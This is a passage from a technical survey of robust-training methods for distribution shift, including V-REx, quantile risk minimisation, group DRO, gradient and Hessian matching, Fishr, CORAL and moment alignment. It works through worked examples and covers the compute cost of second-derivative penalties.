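$$\nabla\mathrm{Var}=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)=\frac2m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)\nabla R_e.$$

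The term with $\nabla\bar R$ drops out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Adding the gradient of $\bar R$ gives

$$\nabla L=\frac1m\sum_e\big[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big]\nabla R_e.$$

V-REx is therefore ordinary training in which each environment has a weight that changes at each step. The weights depend only on the current risks, so the method needs no second derivatives. An environment with above-average risk gets more weight. If its risk is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the average, its weight is negative and the training step pushes its risk up.

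On Colored MNIST, the shape rule has the lower V-REx objective when $\beta$ exceeds about 44. Krueger and colleagues ran the task with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, changing only the penalty. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy and minimax REx 66.1%, close to IRM's 66.9%. Group DRO reached 22.3%, not far above ERM. Those settings had been chosen using the test environment, so these figures are also best cases.

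### Equal risk and equal classifiers

IRM and REx impose different conditions, and neither implies the other. IRM requires that no change of classifier head would lower the risk in any environment, but the risks may differ between environments. REx requires the risks to be equal, which is possible even when a different head would lower the risk in every environment.

Both can come apart in the three-variable example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The rule $\hat Y=X_1$ is invariant, but its risks are 10 and 20, with a variance of 25. The rule $\hat Y=X_2$ has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments, although the best weight on $X_2$ differs between them. For weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, the two risks differ by

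$$10\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big],$$

which is zero only at $a=0$, $b=1$. The one predictor that satisfies REx perfectly uses nothing but the spurious feature.

No choice of $\beta$ makes V-REx select the invariant predictor. The pooled ERM solution has risks of 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004, so its average risk and its penalty are both lower than the invariant predictor's. As $\beta$ grows, the V-REx solution's weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.94 towards 1, which raises the error in a new environment with $\sigma^2=0.01$ from 0.88 towards 1.

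Starting from the invariant predictor doesn't help either. There, the slopes of the average risk and the variance with respect to $b$ are −30 and −100, so both terms push weight onto $X_2$. Wang and colleagues find that, in general, the leading term of the V-REx penalty near a shortcut-free predictor depends on how the environments' baseline risks vary together with the strength of the shortcut. If the shortcut is stronger where the baseline risk is higher, as in this example, the penalty favours using the shortcut. If the baseline risks are equal, the leading term vanishes and the penalty starts at fourth order, like IRMv1's.

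The cause of the trouble is unequal label noise, meaning that $Y$ is harder to predict from its causes in one environment than in another. Let the three noise terms have separate variances $\sigma_1^2$ for $X_1$, $\sigma_Y^2$ for $Y$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for $X_2$. The risk is then

$$R(a,b)=\sigma_1^2(1-a-b)^2+\sigma_Y^2(1-b)^2+\sigma_2^2b^2,$$

and for the risk to stay constant, whatever multiplies a changing variance must be zero:

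| Variance that changes | Condition for equal risk | Best predictor that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_2^2$ only | $b=0$ | $\hat Y=X_1$ |
| $\sigma_Y^2$ only | $b=1$ | $\hat Y=X_2$ |
| $\sigma_1^2$ only | $a+b=1$ | same as ERM |
| $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ together | $a=0$, $b=1$ | $\hat Y=X_2$ |

Krueger and colleagues derive the first two rows and report the same pattern on the linear tasks from the IRM paper. REx recovered the weights about as well as IRM when the noise in the effects varied, but when the label noise varied, its squared error on the weights of non-causal variables reached 19.2 in one task, compared with 0.10 for IRM.

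They tried to fix this by subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's risk. This reduced the largest errors but made REx much worse on the tasks with constant label noise. The three-variable example suggests why. The variance of $Y$ is $2\sigma^2$, twice the part that no function of $X_1$ can predict, so the adjusted risks of $\hat Y=X_1$ are −10 and −20, which are still unequal. Always predicting zero has an adjusted risk of 0 in both environments. Subtracting only the label noise would work, but estimating it requires knowing which features are causes.

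Real data could easily have this problem. If 5% of the labels are wrong at one hospital and 20% at another, even a perfect diagnostic rule has unequal risks, and a large $\beta$ favours a network that does worse at the first hospital. Colored MNIST avoids the issue because 25% of its labels are wrong in every environment.

### Shifts in the inputs

Equal risk is more useful under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The full input then already gives an invariant predictor, so the IRM constraint has no advantage over ERM. But a model with limited capacity or data can still fit common inputs well and rare ones badly, and then fail when the rare ones become common.

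Krueger and colleagues give the example of a model that must guess which of two kinds of input it has received. Suppose that each wrong guess has a loss of 1 and that kind A makes up 60% of the inputs in one training environment and 70% in the other. Models trained with ERM or group DRO always guess A, so their risk is 0.4 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second. If only 10% of inputs are A in a new environment, their risk rises to 0.9. The only strategy with equal training risks is to guess by coin toss, which has a risk of 0.5 in every environment. This is the lowest worst-case risk possible over all mixes of the two kinds, but it is higher than the risk of always guessing A in either training environment.

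The image experiments used three variants of Colored MNIST that kept the changing link between colour and label and also shifted the inputs. One variant changed the balance between low and high digits, another the balance among particular digits, and the third the balance between two versions of each colour. V-REx significantly outperformed IRM on all three. However, in a search over 340 random settings at each level of imbalance, IRM never did better than chance under strong imbalance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants.

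They also trained agents on two simulated robot-control tasks, adding copies of some state variables to the agents' observations. They scaled these copies by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test environment. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM, even though noise levels also vary in such tasks.

### Quantile risk minimisation

Equalising the risks completely can greatly reduce accuracy, and a user has no obvious way to choose $\beta$. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace $\beta$ with a probability $\alpha$. They treat environments as random draws from a larger population, such as all the hospitals in a country, so each predictor has a distribution of risks. Quantile risk minimisation selects the predictor whose distribution has the lowest $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha=0.9$, the quantile is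 the lowest level that the risk stays below in 90% of environments. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is the median risk.

The few risks seen in training must stand in for the whole distribution. One option is to fit a Gaussian with their mean $\bar R$ and sample standard deviation $s$. The objective becomes

$$\bar R+z\,s,\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian. The other option, which they use when they don't know the shape of the distribution, is to smooth the observed risks with a kernel density estimate. Both put some probability on risks higher than any in training, so both extrapolate.

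Eastwood and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk. The Gaussian case takes two steps. Let $f_0$ be any predictor with the same risk $\mu_0$ in all training environments. Its standard deviation is zero, so its objective is $\mu_0$ for every $\alpha$, and the minimiser must satisfy

$$\bar R+z\,s\le\mu_0,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad s\le\frac{\mu_0-\bar R}{z}\le\frac{\mu_0}{z}$$

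for any loss that is never negative. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $z$ grows without limit and $s$ goes to zero, while the mean risk stays at or below $\mu_0$. The growth is slow, since $z$ is 2.3 at $\alpha=0.99$ and still only 3.7 at 0.9999. The kernel version has the same limit if the amount of smoothing shrinks only when the spread of the risks does.

Eastwood and colleagues state that any method that infers causes from equal risks requires label noise to be equal across environments. The noise is unequal in the three-variable example, so quantile risk minimisation also ends at $\hat Y=X_2$.

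With enough environments, though, $\alpha$ can stay well below 1, and the method then limits bad outcomes without requiring equal risks. Eastwood and colleagues tested it on animal photographs, using 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. At $\alpha=0.99$, the risk at the 99th percentile of the new cameras was 3.44, compared with 4.99 for ERM, 5.29 for group DRO and 6.95 for IRM. The average risk also fell, from 1.31 with ERM to 0.99. On a set of molecules, the method reduced the worst risk from ERM's 16.0 to 7.2, but its average risk was slightly higher (0.053 against 0.051). Interpreting $\alpha$ as a probability requires the new environments to come from the same population as the old ones, which Eastwood and colleagues concede is rarely true.

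### The worst training risk

Group DRO also reweights the environments' gradients, but it cannot extrapolate. In the following table, the weights add up to one and each environment has the same amount of data:

| Method | Weight on the gradient of environment $e$ |
|---|---|
| ERM | $1/m$ |
| Group DRO | 1 if $e$ has the highest risk, otherwise 0 |
| Minimax REx | $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$ if $e$ has the highest risk, otherwise $\lambda_{\min}$ |
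| V-REx | $\big[1+2\beta(R_e-\bar R)\big]/m$ |
| Quantile risk, Gaussian | $1/m+z(R_e-\bar R)/\big((m-1)s\big)$ |

V-REx pushes the risks together less strongly as they converge. In the quantile method, dividing by $s$ keeps this push from weakening, so no single $\beta$ corresponds to a given $\alpha$. With two environments, the Gaussian quantile objective is the same as minimax REx, with $\alpha=0.99$ corresponding to $\lambda_{\min}\approx-1.1$.

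Without negative weights, group DRO depends on the training data containing the right groups. On Colored MNIST, every mixture of the training environments still favours predicting from colour. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) instead defines groups by the label and the spurious feature together. Its Waterbirds task has land and water birds on land and water backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Those 56 images form their own group, so a network that relies on the background has a high worst-group risk. Mixtures of such groups can even reverse the usual link between bird and background. The user must know the spurious feature in advance and label it in the training data.

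Even then, group DRO worked reliably only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Once every group's training loss is near zero, reweighting the groups has almost no effect. On celebrity photographs, ERM and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group under standard training. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights, group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. V-REx has the same weakness, because its penalty on differences in risk also nearly vanishes when all the risks are near zero.

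Label noise also affects group DRO, because the noisiest environment can determine the maximum risk. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) propose subtracting the lowest achievable risk in each environment from that environment's risk. In a constructed case with one noise-free and one noisy environment, this reduces the largest excess over the lowest achievable risk from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither this baseline nor any other would fix the three-variable example.

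### A direct comparison from 2026

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RMBRec*, compare the REx variance penalty with IRMv1 inside a shopping recommender. Their environments are kinds of behaviour, such as viewing an item, adding it to a cart and buying it. The measure is the share of users whose held-out purchase appears among the top ten recommendations:

| Dataset | Neither penalty | IRMv1 | REx |
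|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 0.1321 | 0.1456 | 0.1462 |
| TMall | 0.1360 | 0.1411 | 0.1549 |
| Beibei | 0.0871 | 0.0913 | 0.0924 |

REx came first on all three datasets, but only the TMall gap is more than about 1%. The comparison covers one recommender and only Chinese shopping data. It also doesn't measure out-of-distribution accuracy, because purchases are one of the training environments and the test consists of later purchases by the same users. Views are probably a noisier sign of what people want than purchases, so label noise may well differ between the environments. That can do harm in a new environment, but a test on the same users and a behaviour already seen in training would be unlikely to reveal it.

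## Penalising differences in gradients and curvature

Two environments can have the same risk even though training on one would change the network's parameters quite differently from training on the other. V-REx can't detect such differences because it compares only the risk, which is a single number per environment. Comparing gradients or Hessians is a much stricter test, because the gradient has one number per parameter and the Hessian has one per pair of parameters.

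### The variance of the gradients

Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) comes from Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives its usual working form:

$$L_{\text{IGA}}=\sum_eR_e(\theta)+\lambda V,\qquad V=\frac1m\sum_e\|\nabla R_e(\theta)-\bar g\|^2.$$

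Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters and $\bar g$ is the average of the $m$ gradients. $V$ is the variance of each gradient component across environments, summed over the parameters.

Koyama and Yamaguchi start by requiring the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment. They represent each environment's distribution by the network after a small gradient step on that environment's risk, and the pooled distribution by the network after a step on the average risk. The average divergence between the two is then roughly proportional to $V$. Their full objective also evaluates the risk at $\theta-\alpha\bar g$, the parameters after the pooled step, instead of at $\theta$.

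The working form drops that step, which can change the answer. In one of their examples, $X_1$ is standard Gaussian, $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2=sY+\text{noise}$, where both noises have variance 1 and the strength $s$ differs between environments. The gradients agree across environments only at $\hat Y=2X_1$, where the residual $Y-2X_1$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ and the gradients therefore do not depend on $s$. But this rule has a mean squared error of 2, the same as always predicting zero, while $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error of 1. A pooled step with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ moves the weight on $X_1$ from 2 to 1, which gives the right rule. Without the step, increasing $\lambda$ moves the solution towards $2X_1$.

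In the three-variable example, IGA ends at the same wrong predictor as V-REx:

| Predictor | Gradients at $\sigma^2=10$ and $20$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat Y=X_1$ (invariant) | $(0,-20)$ and $(0,-40)$ | 100 |
| Pooled ERM solution | $(0,0.625)$ and $(0,-0.625)$ | 0.39 |
| $\hat Y=X_2$ | $(0,2)$ and $(0,2)$ | 0 |

Koyama and Yamaguchi's theory excludes this case because it requires the whole distribution of $Y$ given the invariant features, including the noise, to stay the same. It also requires every environment to have a counterpart in which the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction. For a photograph of a dog on grass, this would be the same dog in the same light in front of a green screen. If all possible photographs show animals in their natural habitats, no such counterpart exists, and the background can always improve the prediction.

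They also show that, for a suitable $\lambda$, the full objective approximately bounds the risk in any weighted combination of the training environments whose weights add up to one and all exceed $-\eta$. A larger $\eta$ requires a larger $\lambda$. IGA therefore allows some extrapolation, as minimax REx does.

The main practical difficulty is that gradients estimated from small batches vary even if the environments are identical, which inflates $V$. Koyama and Yamaguchi trained on full batches and could not get a good predictor with smaller ones, which kept them from using larger image datasets. Multiplying differences from two independent batches, as IRMv1 does with its derivatives, would in principle remove this bias. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses the initials IGA for a different method, which shrinks the updates to parameters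 whose gradients vary between environments.

### The inner product of the gradients

A small training step on one environment lowers the risk in another if the inner product of their gradients is positive. Inter-domain gradient matching (IDGM), from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, rewards this directly:

$$L_{\text{IDGM}}=\frac1m\sum_eR_e-\gamma\,\widehat G,\qquad \widehat G=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\nabla R_i\cdot\nabla R_j.$$

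Expanding the products shows how this relates to IGA:

$$\widehat G=\|\bar g\|^2-\frac{V}{m-1}.$$

IDGM penalises the same variance as IGA but also rewards a large average gradient. When the ERM solution is already optimal in every environment, all the gradients there are zero, so $V$ is zero too and IGA has the same solution as ERM. $\widehat G$ is also zero there, but it can rise nearby. If the curvature in some direction is $h$ in every environment, moving a distance $t$ raises the risk by $\tfrac12ht^2$ and $\widehat G$ by $h^2t^2$. The move lowers the IDGM objective whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(2h)$.

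Shi and colleagues built a small dataset to show why leaving the ERM solution can help. Each input consists of four features that are 0 or 1:

| Share of examples | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0 |
| 40% | 1100 | 1010 | 1001 | 1 |
| 10% | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 in 70% of cases, 1 in 30% |

The first feature alone gives 93% accuracy in every environment. The second gives 97% in the first training environment but 57% in the other two. A linear model trained with ERM used the second and third features together and got 97% accuracy in training but 57% in the test. A model trained with IDGM got 93% in both training and the test. Fish, a first-order approximation to IDGM, did equally well.

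ERM's rule is the best possible in both training environments and has the same risk in each. The penalties of IGA, IRMv1 and V-REx are therefore all zero at that rule, so none of them would move training away from it.

The 36-point gap in test accuracy comes from how ERM and IDGM classify the input 1000. The fourth feature is always 0 in training, so its weight stays at 0 and the model gives the new input 1001 the same score as 1000. ERM classifies 1000 as negative, which is right 70% of the time, so it gets every new positive example wrong. IDGM classifies 1000 as positive and gets the new examples right, though it still gives the second and third features weights of 0.2 each, half the weight of the first. ERM would do better in a new environment made up mostly of 1000 inputs.

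Rewarding large gradients also causes a problem, because $\widehat G$ can grow without limit. Shi and colleagues avoided exploding gradients by dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. In the three-variable example, this normalised product is 1 for $\hat Y=X_1$, for $\hat Y=X_2$ and for always predicting zero, so it does not distinguish between them. $\hat Y=X_2$ has by far the lowest risk of the three.

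### The variance of per-example gradients

When each environment's average gradient is near zero, comparing the averages reveals little. The gradients of individual examples still differ, however, especially if the labels are noisy. Fishr, the method of Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compares how much they differ. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of environment $e$, and $g_e$ the average over its $n_e$ examples. Then

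$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_i(g_e^i-g_e)^2,\qquad L=\frac1m\sum_eR_e+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e\|v_e-\bar v\|^2.$$

The square in $v_e$ applies to each coordinate separately, so $v_e$ has one variance per parameter. The vector $\bar v$ is the average of $v_e$ over the environments.

These variances approximate the diagonal of the Hessian. Take a yes-or-no classifier with a linear head, cross-entropy loss, features $z$ and predicted probability $p$. For one example with label $y$, the first and second derivatives with respect to the weight on feature $z_j$ are

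$$(p-y)z_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(1-p)z_j^2.$$

If the label really is 1 with probability $p$ for such inputs, the average of $(p-y)^2$ is $p(1-p)$. The mean squared gradient then equals the mean second derivative. If the average gradient is zero, the mean squared gradient is also the gradient's variance.

For a whole network, the argument first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It then replaces those labels with the actual ones and subtracts the mean gradient, which is near zero at convergence.

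Using the actual labels is the weak step, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that theory does not fully justify it. Networks are often overconfident. If a network predicts label 1 with probability $p = 0.99$ for inputs that have that label only 75% of the time, the mean of $(p-y)^2$ is 0.245 while $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099, so the squared gradient overstates the curvature by a factor of about 25.

The approximation worked well on Colored MNIST. For a network trained with ERM, the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the Hessian diagonal was over 0.9999 for the classifier head and over 0.996 for all weights. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so these figures alone don't rule out errors like the one above. More relevantly, training with Fishr reduced the squared difference between the two environments' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 with ERM to 0.00027.

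The squared difference in risk also fell, from 0.01 to 0.0000038, because the gradient with respect to the head's bias is $p-y$, and its mean square is the mean squared error. Fishr therefore includes a version of the V-REx penalty that uses squared error in place of cross-entropy, and it shares that penalty's weakness under unequal label noise.

### Matching Hessians

Differences in curvature matter because training never stops exactly at the minimum. Suppose two environments have the same minimum, but the curvature along some direction is 0.1 in one and 10 in the other. A small error along that direction that raises the risk by 0.01 in the first environment raises it by 1 in the second.

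Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turn this into a bound in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*. They define a classifier head's excess risk as its risk minus the lowest achievable risk, and consider all heads whose excess risk in a training environment $S$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The transfer measure $T$ is the largest increase in excess risk from $S$ to a new environment $N$ among these heads.

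The proof assumes that both environments have the same best head $\theta^*$ and that the risk is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. A head at a distance $\|\Delta\|$ from $\theta^*$ then has an excess risk of at least $\tfrac\mu2\|\Delta\|^2$ in $S$, so every head under consideration satisfies $\|\Delta\|^2\le\delta$ with $\delta=2\varepsilon/\mu$. Both gradients are zero at $\theta^*$, which leaves only the curvature terms:

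$$T\approx\max_{\|\Delta\|^2\le\delta}\tfrac12\Delta^\top(H_N-H_S)\Delta\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_N-H_S\|.$$

The new environment's Hessian $H_N$ is unknown during training, so Hemati and colleagues match the training environments' Hessians to each other by penalising $\frac1m\sum_e\|H_e-\bar H\|^2$ for the classifier head. Because the bound requires a common minimum, they also add IGA's penalty on the head gradients.

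Hemati and colleagues estimate the Hessians in two ways. The first compares the Hessian-vector products $H_e\nabla R_e$, which shrink as the gradients approach zero and so provide little information about curvature late in training. The second, Hutchinson's method, estimates each Hessian's diagonal by drawing a vector $r$ of random signs and multiplying $r$ by $H_er$ entry by entry. Entry $i$ of the result is $H_{ii}$ plus terms containing $r_ir_j$ for $j\neq i$, which average to zero over many draws, leaving the diagonal. Hemati and colleagues used 100 draws per environment.

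The gradient term matters more than the theory suggests. For the yes-or-no classifier above, the head's Hessian is the average of $p(1-p)zz^\top$, which does not contain the label. On Colored MNIST, a rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence has practically the same Hessian in both training environments, since both have equal numbers of red and green digits, so the Hessian penalty alone would barely penalise it. The gradient penalty does penalise the rule because, with colour coded as $\pm1$, the gradient for the colour weight is $+0.05$ in the environment where colour is 80% reliable and $-0.05$ where it is 90% reliable.

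On Colored MNIST, Hemati and colleagues raised the gradient and Hessian penalties at the same step. They report that the Hessian distance then fell sharply and test accuracy immediately rose, but this does not show which penalty helped. In a separate test on sketches, matching Hessians alone did better than matching gradients alone, and matching both did best.

### Matching feature covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the features themselves. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed its neural-network version for adapting a model to one known target environment with unlabelled data. With $d$ features and covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ for the source and the target, the penalty is

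$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2,$$

where the norm sums the squares of all entries. To prepare for unknown environments, researchers apply it between the training environments instead. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could reduce the penalty to zero by mapping every input to the same point, so CORAL needs the ordinary loss alongside it.

CORAL is close to Hessian matching. With squared error, the Hessian of a linear head is $2\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$, which equals twice the covariance if the features have mean zero. With cross-entropy, the Hessian includes a factor $p(1-p)$ that gives more weight to uncertain examples. In the three-variable example, both methods penalise the correct feature $X_1$ because its variance differs between the environments.

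CORAL fails on Colored MNIST because it ignores labels. If shape and colour are each coded as $\pm1$, their covariance is 0.3 in one training environment and 0.4 in the other, so CORAL penalises a network that keeps both as separate features. Keeping only one removes the penalty, and keeping colour gives a lower training loss than keeping shape. Ramé and colleagues also attribute the failure to CORAL ignoring labels.

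For the head of a yes-or-no classifier, the methods compare the following quantities:

| Method | Quantity compared between environments | Uses labels |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | mean loss | yes |
| IGA and IDGM | mean of $(p-y)z$ | yes |
| Fishr | variance of each entry of $(p-y)z$ | yes |
| Hessian matching | mean of $p(1-p)zz^\top$ | only through an added gradient penalty |
| CORAL | covariance of $z$ | no |

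All of these except V-REx leave open the rescaling loophole that Arjovsky and colleagues closed in IRMv1 by fixing the head. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten shrinks the CORAL penalty, and the parts of the Fishr and Hessian penalties that concern only the head's weights, by a factor of 10,000. The terms for the bias do not shrink this way.

### A common theory: moment alignment

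Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, extend Hemati and colleagues' argument to several training environments and use it to connect IRMv1, gradient matching and Hessian matching. For any head $h$ that is near-optimal in training, they bound the risk in a target environment $N$ by

$$R_N(h)\le R_S(h)+\big(R_N^*-R_S^*\big)+\tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}T_{ij}.$$

Here $S$ is a distribution chosen to lie centrally among the training environments, the starred terms are the lowest risks that near-optimal heads can achieve, and $T_{ij}$ is the transfer measure between training environments $i$ and $j$. Matching derivatives affects only the last term. If the target has noisier labels, $R_N^*$ is higher whatever penalty is used.

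If one head $\theta^*$ is optimal in every environment, as the IRM problem requires, the transfer measure from the training environments to the target is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\delta\max_{i\ne j}\|H_i-H_j\|_F$$

plus smaller terms, with all derivatives taken at $\theta^*$. Higher derivatives contribute terms with higher powers of $\delta$.

Usually no head is optimal everywhere. Chen and colleagues then take $\theta^*$ to be a compromise: among heads that no small change would improve in all environments at once, it has the smallest maximum gradient. The bound becomes

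$$\tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}\Big[(q_j-q_i)+\sqrt\delta\,\|\nabla R_j-\nabla R_i\|+\tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_j-H_i\|_F\Big],$$

again plus smaller terms, where $q_e$ is the excess risk of the compromise in environment $e$. Each method reduces a different part:

- IRMv1, which Chen and colleagues write with the gradient for the whole head, makes every environment's gradient small. If no gradient is longer than $g$, the gradient term contributes at most $\sqrt\delta\,g$. Strong convexity then keeps each $q_e$ small as well.
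- Gradient matching reduces the difference $\|\nabla R_j-\nabla R_i\|$. It does not by itself make the gradients small. At $\hat Y=X_2$ in the three-variable example, they are equal but not zero.
- Hessian matching reduces the last term. CORAL and Fishr do so approximately.

This explains why matching both gradients and Hessians could work better than matching only one. Chen and colleagues' method penalises differences in both. On celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the worst-performing group rose when the penalties took effect, but they too switched both on at the same time.

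The theory treats the features as fixed and assumes the risk is strongly convex in the head. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the head's weights guarantees strong convexity, but a weak penalty may guarantee very little curvature. With a minimum curvature of 0.0001 and an allowed excess risk of 0.01, $\delta$ is 200, and the bound must cover heads up to 14 units from $\theta^*$, where an expansion that is accurate only close to $\theta^*$ may be useless.

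The more restrictive assumption is that the target is a mixture of the training environments, with no negative weights. Chen and colleagues defend it by noting that mixtures of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result requires choosing the Gaussians freely, and the training environments are given. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail and that users may be unable to check it.

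Assuming that the target is a mixture of the training environments excludes extrapolation, the main reason for using these methods. The Colored MNIST test environment, for example, is not such a mixture. If the target is a mixture, group DRO offers a simpler guarantee, because it minimises the highest risk that any mixture can have.

Matching derivatives can still help outside the mixtures. The Colored MNIST test environment corresponds to weights of 8 and −7, so its gradient is

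$$\nabla R_{\text{test}}=\nabla R_1+7(\nabla R_1-\nabla R_2).$$

Any difference between the training gradients becomes seven times as large, but if the gradients are equal, the test gradient equals them too. The same holds for the Hessians. This argument fails if the new environment contains something absent from training, like the fourth feature in Shi and colleagues' example.

Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, replace the mixture assumption with a different one: the training environments are $K$ independent random draws from a larger population. They ask how much higher the average risk over that population is after ERM on the $K$ environments, with random noise of variance $\tau^2$ added to each parameter, than at the population's best parameters. The leading terms are

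$$\frac{1}{2K}\operatorname{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma)+\frac{\tau^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\bar H),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradients across environments, both at the best parameters. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

IGA's penalty $V$ estimates the trace of $\Sigma$ without the factor $\bar H^{-1}$, so it weights disagreement equally in every direction. With that factor, disagreement counts most where the risk is flat, because a small difference in gradient there moves the minimum a long way. The factor makes the same gradient variance contribute 10,000 times as much in a direction with curvature 0.01 as in one with curvature 100.

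The other term favours low average curvature rather than equal curvature. Two environments with identical, very steep minima satisfy Hessian matching but still have a large curvature term. Ballas and Diou also construct cases where either term is arbitrarily small while the other is arbitrarily large, so reducing one does not guarantee a low total. Their result is about the population average, so the risk in a rare environment can still be much higher.

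## What second derivatives cost in time and memory

To train on a penalty, a program needs the penalty's gradient. If the penalty is itself built from a gradient, this means differentiating a gradient. Take the squared length of one environment's gradient $g=\nabla R_e$. Its slope with respect to the parameter $\theta_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\sum_i g_i^2=2\sum_i g_i\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta_j},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\nabla\|g\|^2=2Hg,$$

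where $H$ is the Hessian. In the three-variable example, the invariant predictor has $g=(0,-20)$ in the environment with $\sigma^2=10$, and the rows of its Hessian are $(20,20)$ and $(20,42)$. The penalty there is 400 and its gradient is $(-800,-1680)$.

The time and memory these penalties need depend mostly on which parameters they differentiate with respect to. IRMv1 differentiates with respect to a single number at the very end of the network, so its second derivatives add almost no time or memory. But papers often treat all such penalties as computationally demanding for the same reason. Chen and colleagues, for instance, attribute the heavy computation in gradient and Hessian matching to repeated backpropagation, and they include Fishr, which compares the variances of per-example gradients, among these methods.

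### Double backpropagation

Backpropagation computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network and stores each layer's input. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back to the first layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass computes $W^\top\delta$, which it passes to the layer below, and $\delta x^\top$, the gradient for $W$. Each layer therefore takes three matrix products, one forward and two backward.

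Ordinary training can discard $x$ and $\delta$ as soon as it has used them. Training with a gradient penalty can't, because the penalty is a function of $\delta x^\top$, and $\delta$ depends on the weights of all the later layers. The program has to record the backward pass as if it were more layers of the network, then run a second backward pass over the whole record, a method called double backpropagation. Each of the three products in the record leads to two more in the second pass, so a layer takes nine products instead of three, and a training step takes roughly three times the arithmetic of ERM. The record holds every $\delta$ as well as every $x$, so it needs about twice the memory, and more in layers with many intermediate results.

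### Hessian-vector products

None of this forms the Hessian itself. For a fixed vector $v$,

$$Hv=\nabla(g\cdot v)=\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R_e(\theta+tv)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The middle expression describes double backpropagation. Because $g\cdot v$ is a single number, one more backward pass gives its gradient. The expression on the right is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. In forward mode, a program computes that rate alongside the gradient by tracking the rate of change of every intermediate number. Both methods add about six matrix products per layer, as much computation as two gradients, however many parameters there are.

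Computing a full Hessian would take one Hessian-vector product per parameter, and storing it takes memory that grows with the square of the number of parameters. A classifier head with 65 classes and 384 features has 24,960 weights, so each Hessian-vector product has 24,960 entries and takes 0.1 MB in 32-bit numbers. The full Hessian for this head has 623 million entries and takes 2.5 GB, and a matching penalty needs one for each environment. For a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters, the full Hessian would take about 2 million GB.

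Penalties on gradients need only the products. IGA, for example, penalises the variance $V$ of the gradients across $m$ environments, and

$$\nabla V=\frac2m\sum_eH_e(g_e-\bar g).$$

The terms with the average Hessian drop out because the deviations $g_e-\bar g$ add up to zero. That leaves one Hessian-vector product per environment.

The order of differentiation greatly affects memory use. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) measured this on transformers in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. They studied meta-learning, which adjusts settings such as learning rates by differentiating through the training steps, and which needs the same second-derivative products as invariant risk minimisation. All the public code they checked used double backpropagation. They instead applied forward-mode differentiation to an ordinary backward pass, which avoids having to store that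 pass. By their analysis, the memory needed for intermediate results then no longer grows with the number of layers.

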